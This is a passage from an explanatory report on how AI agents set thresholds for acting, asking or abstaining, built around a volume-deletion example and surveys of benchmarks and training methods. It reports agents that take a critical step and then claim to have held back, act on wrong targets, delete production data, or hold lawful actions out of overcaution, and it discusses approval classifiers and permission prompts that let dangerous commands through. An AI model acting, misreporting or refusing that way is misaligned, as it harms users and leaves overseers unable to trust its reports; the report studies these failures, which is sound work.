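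With a margin ratio of 4, the agent would also ask, but only because it asks about every volume with an estimated risk of 0.2%. If it estimated this volume's risk at 0.05%, the total would be 0.25% and the agent would delete the volume.

Whether selective prediction catches the problem depends on how long people wait before they record a deletion as correct. A volume deleted in February may not be missed until the following January. Suppose 1% of the deleted volumes feed yearly jobs, the jobs run at different times of year, and people check for problems for 30 days after each deletion. They have about a 61% chance of finding no errors in 600 deletions, even though the true error rate is twice the limit. If they wait a full year, the chance falls to about 0.2%.

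Quantilization would protect the volume if the base distribution came from administrators who knew about the audit and would never delete the volume. A distribution pooled from decisions about all idle volumes will contain many deletions, and the agent may well draw one.

| Method | What it needs from outside the agent's model | What it bounds | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost rule | The costs of asking, leaving and a wrong deletion | Expected loss, if the estimated risk is right | A biased estimate or an omitted factor |
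| Catch-all probability | A record of past surprises | Nothing by itself; it corrects the average risk | Too few records, or changed conditions |
| Margin ratio | Histories of comparable systems and a thorough assessment of known risk | Nothing strictly; it sets an allowance for total risk | A known risk near zero, or a system unlike those in the histories |
| Selective prediction | Hundreds of past deletions with known results | The error rate on accepted deletions, at a chosen confidence | A new mix of cases, or errors that appear after the check |
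| Quantilization | A trusted base distribution and its average hidden cost | Average hidden cost, at 1/q times the ordinary level | New situations, hidden benefits, or separate draws at each step |
| Worst-case planning with a mentor | A set of models that includes the true one, and a mentor who knows more than the agent | Expected loss under every model in the set | A missing model, a set so broad that the agent always asks, or a mentor who misses the same factor |

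### The order in which to combine them

The team should first reduce the loss from a wrong deletion, because this changes the limit the other methods have to meet. One way is to restrict what the agent can do. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the PocketOS agent's token worked across the whole account, although it was only meant for a limited function.

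Another way is to make deletion reversible. The automated clean-up that AWS describes saves a snapshot, a copy of the data, before deleting a volume. If this reduces the loss for a wrong deletion from 200 to 10, the limit on risk rises from 0.5% to 10%. The agent can then delete the volume with any of the margin ratios, and even under the model with a 5% risk.

The loss doesn't fall to zero. The restored volume has a new identifier, so a job that looks for the old one may fail. Restoring service can also take time. Computing reports that PocketOS had a 30-hour outage. If the team discards snapshots after 90 days, a volume deleted in February will be unrecoverable when the audit runs in January. The loss is then 200 again, so the omitted factor makes the safeguard fail as well as making the estimate wrong.

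If the agent has several possible actions, quantilization comes next, because it selects the proposal that the other methods can then check. If the proposal fails a check, the agent should ask rather than draw again, because redrawing makes the remaining actions more likely than the 1/q bound allows. With q = 0.2, an agent that rejects half its draws and replaces them can make an action ten times as likely as it is among administrators, rather than five times. This raises the limit on average hidden cost from 0.5 to 1.

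The team can have the agent check that the total risk, including a margin, and the risk under the worst plausible model are both below the limit. If either is not, the agent asks. The margin should apply only to the total risk, because adding it to the worst model too would raise that model's risk from 5% to 25%.

Selective prediction belongs last, as a test of the whole system. Every earlier step affects which deletions the agent carries out, so a record from before the team added quantilization describes a different set of deletions. Once the complete system has a long enough record, the team can replace the margin with the measured error rate under the conditions the record covers.

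### Counting the same doubt twice

*Probing the Improbable* (2008), which discusses particle collider safety, splits the probability of disaster into two parts, as the catch-all formula does. The first part covers the case where the safety argument is sound, and the second covers the case where it is flawed. A margin ratio is a rougher estimate of the second part.

In the deletion case, a margin ratio of 4 adds 0.8 percentage points to the risk. A catch-all probability of 0.8%, with deletion always wrong in those cases, adds almost the same amount. A team that adds both amounts gets a total risk of 1.8%, or 5% if it adds the catch-all first and then applies the ratio. It should use only one of them for the same doubt. The catch-all is the better choice if the team has a record of surprises, and the ratio is better if it has a thorough assessment of known risk but little experience with the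 agent.

Padding in the inputs is harder to notice. The Safety Case Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), a guide for the British nuclear industry, gives the example of a radiation dose calculated from three uncertain quantities. If each is set ten times worse than its best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times the best estimate. Bogen (1994), in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, points out that multiplying high percentiles of the inputs gives an even higher percentile of the product. For three independent quantities with equally wide lognormal distributions, multiplying the 95th percentiles gives roughly the 99.8th percentile.

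Suppose someone had already padded the figures in the deletion case, raising the loss from its most likely value of 50 to 200 and the known risk from a best estimate of 0.05% to 0.2%. With the unpadded figures, the expected loss is 0.025, or 0.125 with a margin ratio of 4, and the agent should delete the volume. With the padded figures and the same ratio, the expected loss is 2, which is 80 times the best estimate of 0.025, so the agent asks. Nobody can tell whether the padded loss, the padded risk or the margin made it ask.

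The Safety Case Forum recommends stating each cautious assumption and making the overall result conservative, rather than every element. For the agent, this would mean using best estimates for the costs and the known risk, then adding one explicit margin for caution.

Too much caution can create new dangers. The guide describes a tank of self-heating radioactive liquid with four cooling coils. The coils cooled the liquid too much, so operators took two out of use. A later safety review found that an unused coil could develop a leak, fill with radioactive liquid and carry it outside the shielding when somebody reopened the coil. This never happened, but the excess cooling capacity had created the hazard.

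Unnecessary questions can similarly overload the owner and make their answers worse. Benjamin and colleagues cite a method of analysing human error in which a constant shortage of time makes errors up to five times as likely. If the owner wrongly approves 0.1% of deletions, the expected loss from asking is 1 + 0.001 × 200 = 1.2. If overload raises the rate to 0.5%, the expected loss rises to 2, the same as for leaving the volume alone.

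A margin that applies only to deletion can also lead to the wrong choice. The US National Academies warn that being more cautious about some risks than others can replace a small risk with a large one. Suppose the owner is unavailable and the margin ratio is 4, so deleting the volume and leaving it each have an expected loss of 2. If the volume also holds customer records, with a 0.1% chance of a theft that would cause a loss of 1,000, the expected loss from leaving it rises to 3 and deletion is better. The agent would miss the theft risk if its developers had looked for unknown dangers only in deletion.

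### The margin after someone finds the audit job

Once the team learns about the audit job, it has to decide how much of the margin to keep. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026), guidance from the British finance ministry, works through a similar problem for a construction project. Planners add £66 million to a £100 million cost estimate because such estimates tend to be too low. They then identify a specific risk of £30 million and spend £10 million to prevent it. The general allowance falls from £66 million to £36 million.

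Suppose yearly jobs account for 0.3 of the 0.8 percentage points in the agent's margin. If the team adds a check of the yearly job schedule that always finds them, the margin falls to 0.5 points and the total risk to 0.7%. The agent still has to ask, because the limit is 0.5%.

If the team adds yearly jobs to the agent's model without preventing the harm, the 0.3 points move from the margin to the known risk, which rises to 0.5%. The total stays at 1%. Applying a ratio of 4 to the new known risk would raise the total to 2.5% by counting the yearly jobs again and adding a margin for them.

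The Treasury's formula reduces the general allowance only for risks that planners have prevented, then adds any identified risks that remain. If the planners had left the £30 million risk in place, they would have set aside £96 million. This counts the risk twice if the original £66 million was meant to cover it.

As with the first shared volume, how the team discovered the job affects how much of the margin it should keep. If the team systematically searched every schedule and found this job and no others, it has good grounds for reducing the margin. If it learned of the job because an audit failed, other yearly jobs may still be missing from the model, and the team should keep the full margin until it has searched for them.

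## How language-model agents set their thresholds now

In the deletion example, a team chose the costs, the limit and the margin. Most agents in use have no such numbers written down. A language model reads its instructions and either takes a step or stops, so an observer has to infer its threshold from how often it stops.

### Thresholds inferred from escalation rates

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on records of human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved loans, whether readers judged Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. Each model first predicted the decision, then received its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate.

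Each prompt also included a hint about how accurate the prediction was likely to be, such as that the lender had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju plotted the escalation rate against accuracy, fitted a straight line, and took the accuracy at which the line crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. The last column below shows the cost ratio that would justify that threshold under the cost rule.

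| Model | Implicit threshold | Loss from an error, as a multiple of the cost of asking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means the fitted line stays above 50% even for predictions that are always right. Neither size nor family predicts the threshold. The larger Qwen model escalates much more readily than the smaller one, but the reverse is true of the GPT-5 models.

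These prompts didn't specify how bad an error is compared with a question, so none of the thresholds is wrong in itself, and none shows whether the model adds a margin. GPT-5-nano's 91% threshold would fit an agent that treats errors as 11 times as bad as questions and adds no margin, or one that treats them as four times as bad and adds a margin of 16 points.

Some prompts stated that a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which makes 75% confidence the right threshold for answering. Adding this statement raised Qwen3.5-9B's share of right choices only from 62% to 64%, but adding extended reasoning as well raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini's share rose from 65% to 76% with the statement, and to 87% with more reasoning as well.

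DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated without the hint. If a model escalated 30% of the time without a hint, and also 30% of the time when the hint gave an accuracy of 85%, they put its self-estimate at 85%. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 points on loans and overestimated it by up to 27 on toxic comments. A developer who corrected only for the average bias would add a margin of two points, which would be wrong for both tasks.

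The self-estimates are less certain than the thresholds, because the method assumes that a model escalates only when its estimate of its own accuracy is low. On a fifth set of questions, about who a self-driving car should save in a crash, the six models escalated in 68% to 100% of cases and the hint made little difference, so something other than estimated accuracy seems to cause those escalations.

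### Noticing a reason to stop

*AgentAbstain* tests tool-using agents on 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should act on one task, and the other is the same task with a single change that gives the agent a reason to stop, such as a missing detail, a broken tool, or two records that contradict each other. Refusing and asking for clarification both count as stopping.

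An agent passes a pair only if it gets both versions right. An agent that always acts fails the version with a reason to stop, and one that always refuses fails the version without one, so both score zero. An agent that ignores the content and acts at random with probability a would pass a(1 − a) of pairs on average, which is at most 25%.

Of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 59.5%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 52.5%, and GPT-4o came last with 33.0%. Gemini acted correctly in 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and stopped correctly in 65.4% of the others. Opus acted correctly less often (76.5%) but stopped correctly more often (79.0%), and it was the only model that was better at stopping than at acting.

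Being good at completing tasks did not make a model good at stopping. Of the 17 models, 15 were less likely to stop correctly in the second version of a task when they had completed the first, though the link was weak. The newer Claude and Gemini models stopped correctly more often than their predecessors, while the newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at stopping.

The agents were also no more careful when a task required an action that would change something, such as sending an email or deleting a file. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of these tasks and in 61.8% of tasks that required only a report.

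In the most dangerous failures, the agent took the critical step and then said it had held back, or raised the problem only afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three models called a tool to transfer $5 million, and the transfer failed only because the simulated account didn't hold enough money. Overall, agents acted and then claimed to have abstained in only 2.6% of the tasks with a reason to stop, but GPT-5.1 did so in about 10% of those tasks that involved an action.

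When the reason to stop appeared only during the work, 74% of the agents that failed had already received it in a tool's output and carried on, so more information would not have helped them. The PocketOS agent, by contrast, had not read the documentation that might have warned it.

### Stakes and missing targets

Under the cost rule, an agent should need more confidence when an error would do more damage. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, tested this with UnderSpecBench, a set of 69 routine jobs such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release. They wrote 32 versions of each job, varying how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether it would affect a contained system or a shared one where a mistake would spread.

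The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones. If the loss from an error rises from 50 to 500, the threshold for acting should rise from 0.98 to 0.998, and many of these instructions were too vague for an agent to be that sure. However, the simulated system was the same in both versions and only the wording indicated the greater danger, so the agents may not have inferred a larger loss from it.

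An unclear target had a much larger effect on the results. When the instruction named the target exactly, 68% of the runs in which an agent acted were correct and stayed within scope. With the vaguest descriptions, such as "the old one", only 9% were, and in 75% the agent changed a wrong object. Across all wordings, agents acted on a wrong target or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted, and in 27% to 46% of all runs, depending on the agent.

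How often an agent asked depended on the model and on its harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in about 40% under each of two harnesses. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs under OpenAI's Codex harness but only 10.5% under OpenCode, where it acted more often and stopped more often after just an analysis or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model an explicit tool for asking the user, but did not test this. A team that changes the harness should therefore measure the threshold again, even if it keeps the model.

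### Judging an action and carrying it out

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Each of 156 short scenarios gives an instruction and a proposed action, and the model chooses whether to act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. In 48 pairs of scenarios, only one feature is meant to differ, such as whether a file is moved to the trash or permanently deleted.

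These models did respond to consequences. They chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible, and up to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else. In the remaining pairs, higher stakes reduced how often GPT-5.6 Sol acted by 12 points and how often Opus 4.8 acted by 100 points.

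Thresholds still varied widely between models. Three computer-science students labelled the scenarios. In the scenarios where at least two of them would have stopped, GPT-5.6 Sol chose to act 55% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 20%. The students agreed only moderately with each other, so part of this gap reflects different preferences about when to stop.

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools. All ten models asked less often than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the most cautious model when judging, asked in 47.5% of cases in the first test and 4.2% in the second. The tests differ in several ways (the second doesn't show a proposed action or mention permission), and Pochampally doesn't know which difference matters. But a team can't find an agent's threshold by describing actions to it and asking what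 it would do.

This may explain why Serdar and Mertayak (2026) found almost the opposite problem in *SteerBench-Work*. They gave models 106 workplace decisions, many based on real incidents, and asked them to allow or hold the action in each. Across 30 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the models held 28.1% of the actions they should have allowed and allowed only 1.0% of those they should have held.

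In one scenario, an agent is about to send debt notices to 12,400 people although a legal review has found the method unlawful. All 30 combinations held the notices. In a counterpart, the agent is about to send a single notice that signed checks confirm is lawful and correct, and 24 of the 30 combinations held that one too. Serdar and Mertayak decided which answers were right. Judged instead by the majority view of three other raters, the models were even more overcautious, holding 41.1% of acceptable actions. However, the models only read descriptions and never had a task to finish.

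Models do much better with written rules about when to ask. Pochampally gave three models explicit policies, and their accuracy was between 97% and 100%. A rule such as "always ask before deleting a volume" is therefore more reliable than leaving the model to judge the stakes, at least for the cases the rule mentions.

### A check outside the model

*Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) compared instructions with a checkpoint, a program that intercepts each tool call before it runs. The program first checks that the call contains every required detail. It then tries to confirm the system's state, retrying up to five times. Finally, a separate language model reads the conversation and decides whether the user has approved this particular action. If a check fails, the checkpoint blocks the call and records what was missing.

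The study tested seven models on 144 simulated jobs in personnel management and server operations. In 120 jobs the agent lacked a detail, a confirmation or permission, and in the other 24 it had everything it needed. The table gives the share of hazardous jobs blocked and the share of safe jobs completed for four of the models.

| Model | No instruction | Cautious instruction | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
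| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |

The instruction made GPT-4o and Claude ask for confirmation even after the user had given it, so they completed almost none of the safe jobs. The Gemini models did not have this problem. The checkpoint blocked about nine in ten hazardous jobs with every model, which suggests that a team can replace the model and keep most of this protection.

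GPT-4o's 92% is 22 successes on only 24 safe jobs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 99%. The checks also match the three kinds of gap in the test exactly, because Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian designed both. A checkpoint like this would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent if volume deletion had been on the list of actions that need approval. The checkpoint would not have checked for a shared volume unless somebody had thought to list that as something to confirm.

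### Deployed agents and their users

Developers have begun to publish data on agents in real use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. When it stopped on its own, it most often did so to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval before an action. Claude itself classified the sessions, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

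Some evidence suggests that agents ask about the wrong things. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Koutsopoulos, Zhao and Zhou (2026) gave agents 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses to shifts, with some facts missing. Only some of the missing facts would change the best plan, though the others were worded similarly. The agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only loosely related to which facts mattered. People's answers were also often incomplete, and 43% of their replies after seeing a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it.

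The harness issues permission prompts by rule, whether or not the model is in doubt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" for when people see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

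In a more direct test, a research firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users.

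This changes the value of asking. Suppose that a reviewer approves every right action and catches a share k of the wrong ones. Asking is then better than acting only if k(1 − p)L > c, which gives a threshold for acting of 1 − c/(kL). With L = 50 and c = 1, the threshold is 0.98 for a perfect reviewer, 0.85 for one who catches 13.6% of errors and 0.60 for one who catches 5%. At an estimate of 0.85, acting and asking the second reviewer both have an expected loss of about 7.5. The threshold is lower for a weaker reviewer because asking becomes almost useless, even though acting is no safer.

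Developers have responded by handing most of these decisions to another model. In August 2026 Anthropic began making an automated classifier the default in Claude Code, and it blocked 89% of the commands used in the experiment. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's Codex, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would cross its sandbox boundary. If such a check costs 0.01 instead of 1 and catches 89% of errors, it is worth running on any action whose estimated chance of success is below about 0.9998.

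The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands got through. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. The 89% figure applies to clearly dangerous commands, whereas the PocketOS deletion looked like routine work on a staging volume. Neither figure measures how often a classifier or a person would stop a command like that.

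### Gaps that nobody can see

The benchmarks have a similar limitation. They measure whether an agent notices a gap and responds to it, but give little information about whether it allows for factors it has no way to notice. In *AgentAbstain*, the reason to stop is always in the instruction, the tools or the environment. UnderSpecBench leaves out the target, but an agent can see that several objects fit the description. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's hints state the accuracy directly.

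A paired test can't easily measure that. If a shared volume and a separate one look identical to the agent, it will treat them alike and fail the pair, whatever its threshold. Suppose that three of 100 identical-looking volumes are shared. Deleting them all gives a total loss of 3 × 50 = 150 and asking about them all gives a loss of 100, so the agent should ask every time. A benchmark that counted each unnecessary question as an error would give this agent 97 errors and an agent that deleted everything only three.

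## Training an agent to hold a threshold

A developer who finds that a model acts too readily, or asks too often, can try to change its threshold by training. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is p, answering earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p > λ/(1 + λ). To make answering pay only above a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

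λ = t/(1 − t).

The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 9 for 0.9 and 49 for 0.98. This scoring is equivalent to the cost rule. Adding one point to every outcome in the first deletion example doesn't change which option is best, and it gives 1 for a right action, 0 for asking and −49 for a wrong deletion.

Ordinary grading does not penalize wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that if a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0, answering beats abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give no credit for abstaining. Training a model to score well on such tests teaches it to guess. An agent that earns points only for completed tasks has the same incentive, since stopping to ask earns no more than a wrong deletion.

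Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold and the matching penalty in each question's instructions. One model could then work for every threshold, whereas an unstated penalty forces a compromise. They acknowledge that their scheme treats all errors as equally bad and ignores hidden context, such as when a user asks about phones but means landlines.

### Training with a stated target

An early attempt by Wu and colleagues to train a model this way failed. The model made about as many errors whatever target the prompt stated. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to GRPO, a common method of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of responses to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes responses with positive results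 more likely and those with negative results less likely.

Suppose that six of eight responses abstain and two are wrong. With a penalty of 1, the average reward is −0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each abstention gets 0.58 and each error gets −1.73. With a penalty of 49, every reward, the average and the standard deviation are 49 times as large, so each response gets the same value as before. The size of the penalty, which was supposed to set the threshold, therefore has no effect here. It matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

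He et al. stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Large penalties then made training unstable, so they also multiplied all the rewards for a given target by the same factor, which shrinks the largest penalties without moving the threshold. Across eight sets of questions, raising the target from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a small model's abstention rate from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered from about 68% to 81%. The model responds to the target, but its accuracy at the highest setting was still below the intended 90%.

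The method did worst on SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions. A larger model could answer only about 8% of them correctly, and its accuracy fell short of the target by 37 percentage points on average. Choosing at random which questions to answer would have produced about the same shortfall. Training made the model answer fewer of these questions, but its remaining answers were hardly more likely to be right.

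On competition mathematics, accuracy generally met the target for targets up to 0.95, although training used targets only up to 0.90. The deletion example needs a threshold of 0.98, or 0.996 with a margin ratio of 4, and these results don't show that a model can hold a threshold that high.

### Abstaining from everything

The same scoring rule can teach a model to abstain from every question. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, trained models on a mix of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. They tracked 500 questions that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could nearly always answer. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When the researchers made it answer anyway, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time.

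Errors on hard questions make the model less likely to answer any question, including easy ones. Once it rarely answers, it rarely earns the points that would reverse the change. The KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to its original behavior, weakens along with the effect of the reward. The training update multiplies both by the probability of answering times the probability of abstaining, and this product approaches zero as the model stops answering. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from below zero towards zero, which looks like progress.

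When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and took more than 6,000 to recover.

Other researchers have met the same problem. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap" early in training, when the groups of responses that teach abstention mostly contain only wrong answers and abstentions. Training then favors abstaining, and once every response abstains, the rewards no longer differ and learning stops. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports a case where search agents were trained with a penalty of only 0.1 for a wrong answer. At that penalty, an agent that has found the relevant evidence should answer whenever its confidence is above about 9%. But with GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, the agents abstained on 61% to 79% of answerable cases within 50 steps.

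*TIAR* (2026) proposes varying the reward for abstaining with the difficulty of the question. The reward is 1 if the model always gets the question wrong, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and −1 if it always succeeds. This strengthens the training signal on very easy and very hard questions. However, with a penalty of 1 for errors, the best threshold for answering is still a 0.5 chance of being right.

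### Training a confidence report

Che and colleagues recommend having the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, then applying the threshold only in use. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had already trained a model in this way. If the model reports a confidence of q, its reward is

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one.

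If an answer has probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the model reports a confidence q equal to p, which gives p². The model therefore maximizes its average reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true probability. Without the 1 point for a right answer, the best average reward for that answer would be −p(1 − p), and a model with a 40% chance of being right could do better by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and reporting a confidence of zero.

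The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.03 on questions like those in training, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training. Accuracy was nearly the same, at 62.1% and 63.0% respectively. On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 in the original model. The training therefore helped with unfamiliar material, but an agent with a threshold of 0.98 can't rely on estimates that are off by 21 points on average.

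Thresholds are also harder to apply when a model reports its confidence coarsely. A model that He and colleagues trained with this reward reported confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so no threshold could separate a 97% chance from a 99% chance. Che and colleagues avoided this by calculating confidence from the model's internal state instead of asking for it in words. Their larger model answered 98% of questions with 94% accuracy, though this was a single run on short factual questions.

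### Learning the rule but not the reliability

A model can learn to apply the cost rule without learning how reliable its own predictions are. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju improved two models' escalation decisions by stating the costs and allowing extended reasoning, though for Qwen3.5-9B the reasoning made no difference unless they also stated the costs.

They then fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on worked cost comparisons. Each example converted the accuracy stated in the prompt to an error rate, multiplied it by the cost ratio, and compared the result with 1, the cost of escalating. For an accuracy of 90% and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4, which is less than 1, so the model should act. After this training, the model scored 100% on nearly every test, including predictions of film preferences, a subject left out of the fine-tuning.

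When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model still did the calculation correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. With a made-up figure of 80%, it will act at cost ratios of 2 and 4 and escalate at 8 and above, regardless of the case. That is often correct, because very low or very high stakes are enough to determine the right choice in most cases. But at a ratio of 4, the threshold is 75%, close to the model's real accuracy, and only 48% to 68% of its choices were right.

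The fine-tuning taught the model how to use an accuracy figure but not how to produce one, so the figure has to come from elsewhere, such as a record of checked cases. The experiment also illustrates how a model can come to depend on a marker in its training questions, in this case an explicit sentence about accuracy. In other training sets the marker could be subtler, such as a style of wording that appears only when the designers have removed a fact. An agent that relies on such wording would do well on similar tests but fail to ask in ordinary work.

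### Learning when help would make a difference

A team can leave the model unchanged and adjust the threshold while the agent works. *Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for this. The aim is to ask for support, such as a person's answer or a database query, as seldom as possible while keeping the missed-support error below a limit, α. This error is the share of cases where the agent acted alone, out of all cases where support would have materially improved its output.

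Kiyani and colleagues prove that the best policy is to ask for support whenever its value, the chance that it would improve the output, exceeds a cut-off. If the agent is 95% sure of its output and the person would correct any mistake, that value is 5%. The proof counts every question equally, so the agent should ask where support is most likely to help. As with the value of information, this is not always where the agent is least confident.

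Since nobody knows the exact value of support, the method estimates it with a score. The agent asks whenever the score reaches the cut-off. Below the cut-off, it still asks with a small probability μ. If the answer doesn't improve the output, the cut-off stays the same. If the answer does improve it, the cut-off

- rises by ηα when the score was above it, and
- falls by η(1 − μ − α)/μ when the score was below it,

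where η sets the size of the steps.

With α = 0.1, μ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, a useful question above the cut-off raises the cut-off by 0.001, and a useful question below it lowers it by 0.17. The second step is much larger because the agent asks in only one in 20 cases below the cut-off, so each useful question there represents about 19 others that the agent missed. The steps balance when the agent misses 10% of the cases where support would have helped.

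The agent needs the random questions because when it acts without asking, it never finds out what the person would have said. Without them, every useful question would come from above the cut-off, so the cut-off could only rise. The agent would ask less and less, and its record would contain no cases where it should have asked but didn't.

The guarantee requires no assumption about where the cases come from, so it still holds after a move to a new hosting company. But it is loose. With the values above, after 10,000 cases in which support would have helped, it ensures with 95% confidence only that the missed-support error is below about 39%. This bound applies to the error over the whole record, so the error just after the move could be much higher.

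Kiyani and colleagues tested the method on medical diagnosis, questions about tables, household planning and mathematics, with three older models: Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They set α to each model's missed-support error when it decided for itself when to ask, and the method's error converged to that level. With a score learned from the text of the tasks, the method asked less often than the model did on its own in all 12 combinations of task and model. With a score based only on the model's own confidence, the method was erratic and sometimes asked far more often.

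Random questions can reveal an omitted factor, but slowly. If one in 50 deletions below the cut-off involves a shared volume, about 20 in every 1,000 will. With μ = 0.05, the agent asks about one of these 20 and deletes the other 19. If the engineer doesn't notice the shared volume either, the method records that asking made no difference. A team should therefore start with a much higher μ for irreversible actions.

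### Hiding variables during training

A developer could teach an agent to leave a margin for omitted factors by hiding a relevant variable in some training episodes. In the earlier case where one staging volume in 50 is shared, the agent estimates 0.99 when the true chance of success is about 0.97. Training on such cases with a reward for calibrated confidence should lower its estimate to 0.97, a margin of two points, even if it has no representation of shared volumes. But the margin depends on how often the developer hid something harmful, so it will be too small if one volume in 20 is shared in the agent's real job.

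Experiments so far have mostly hidden information in ways an agent could notice. Damani and colleagues trained their model on questions that need two paragraphs of evidence, after removing neither, one or both. The model was well calibrated on similar questions, which suggests that it learned to account for missing evidence, but a careful reader could have seen when evidence was missing.

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained agents to handle bookings and retail requests from a simulated customer, and replaced 20% or 40% of the customer's sentences with the word "inaudible". At 40%, success fell by 7 to 13 points for agents that had trained with complete replies. Training with incomplete replies gave no improvement beyond random variation between runs. A prompt warning that replies might be incomplete made the agents ask five times as often after a hidden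 sentence, but changed their success by less than two points. The agents also reported that about half of the details they had received were missing.

Assigning credit more precisely did help. GRPO normally gives every step of a conversation the same credit, so a well-chosen question gets as much as repeating a failed search. Bao and colleagues had the agent write down, before each action, what the task needed, what was missing and how it was filling the gap. They then assigned credit by comparing steps from different conversations that had reached the same point. On booking tasks with 40% of sentences hidden, this raised a small model's success rate from 72.0% to 76.8%.

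*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information. Four models solved 86% to 91% of its database tasks when they had all the information, but only 5% to 39% when they had to ask for it. The study then trained another model, Qwen3 32B, with a reward of 0.3 for a question about a real gap, −0.1 for a useless question, and a final reward based on the share of gaps it found. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions in software tasks, and vice versa, though the gains were smaller than when training and testing in the same field. This is encouraging evidence of transfer, but each field had only 30 test tasks, and both fields had the same three kinds of planted gap.

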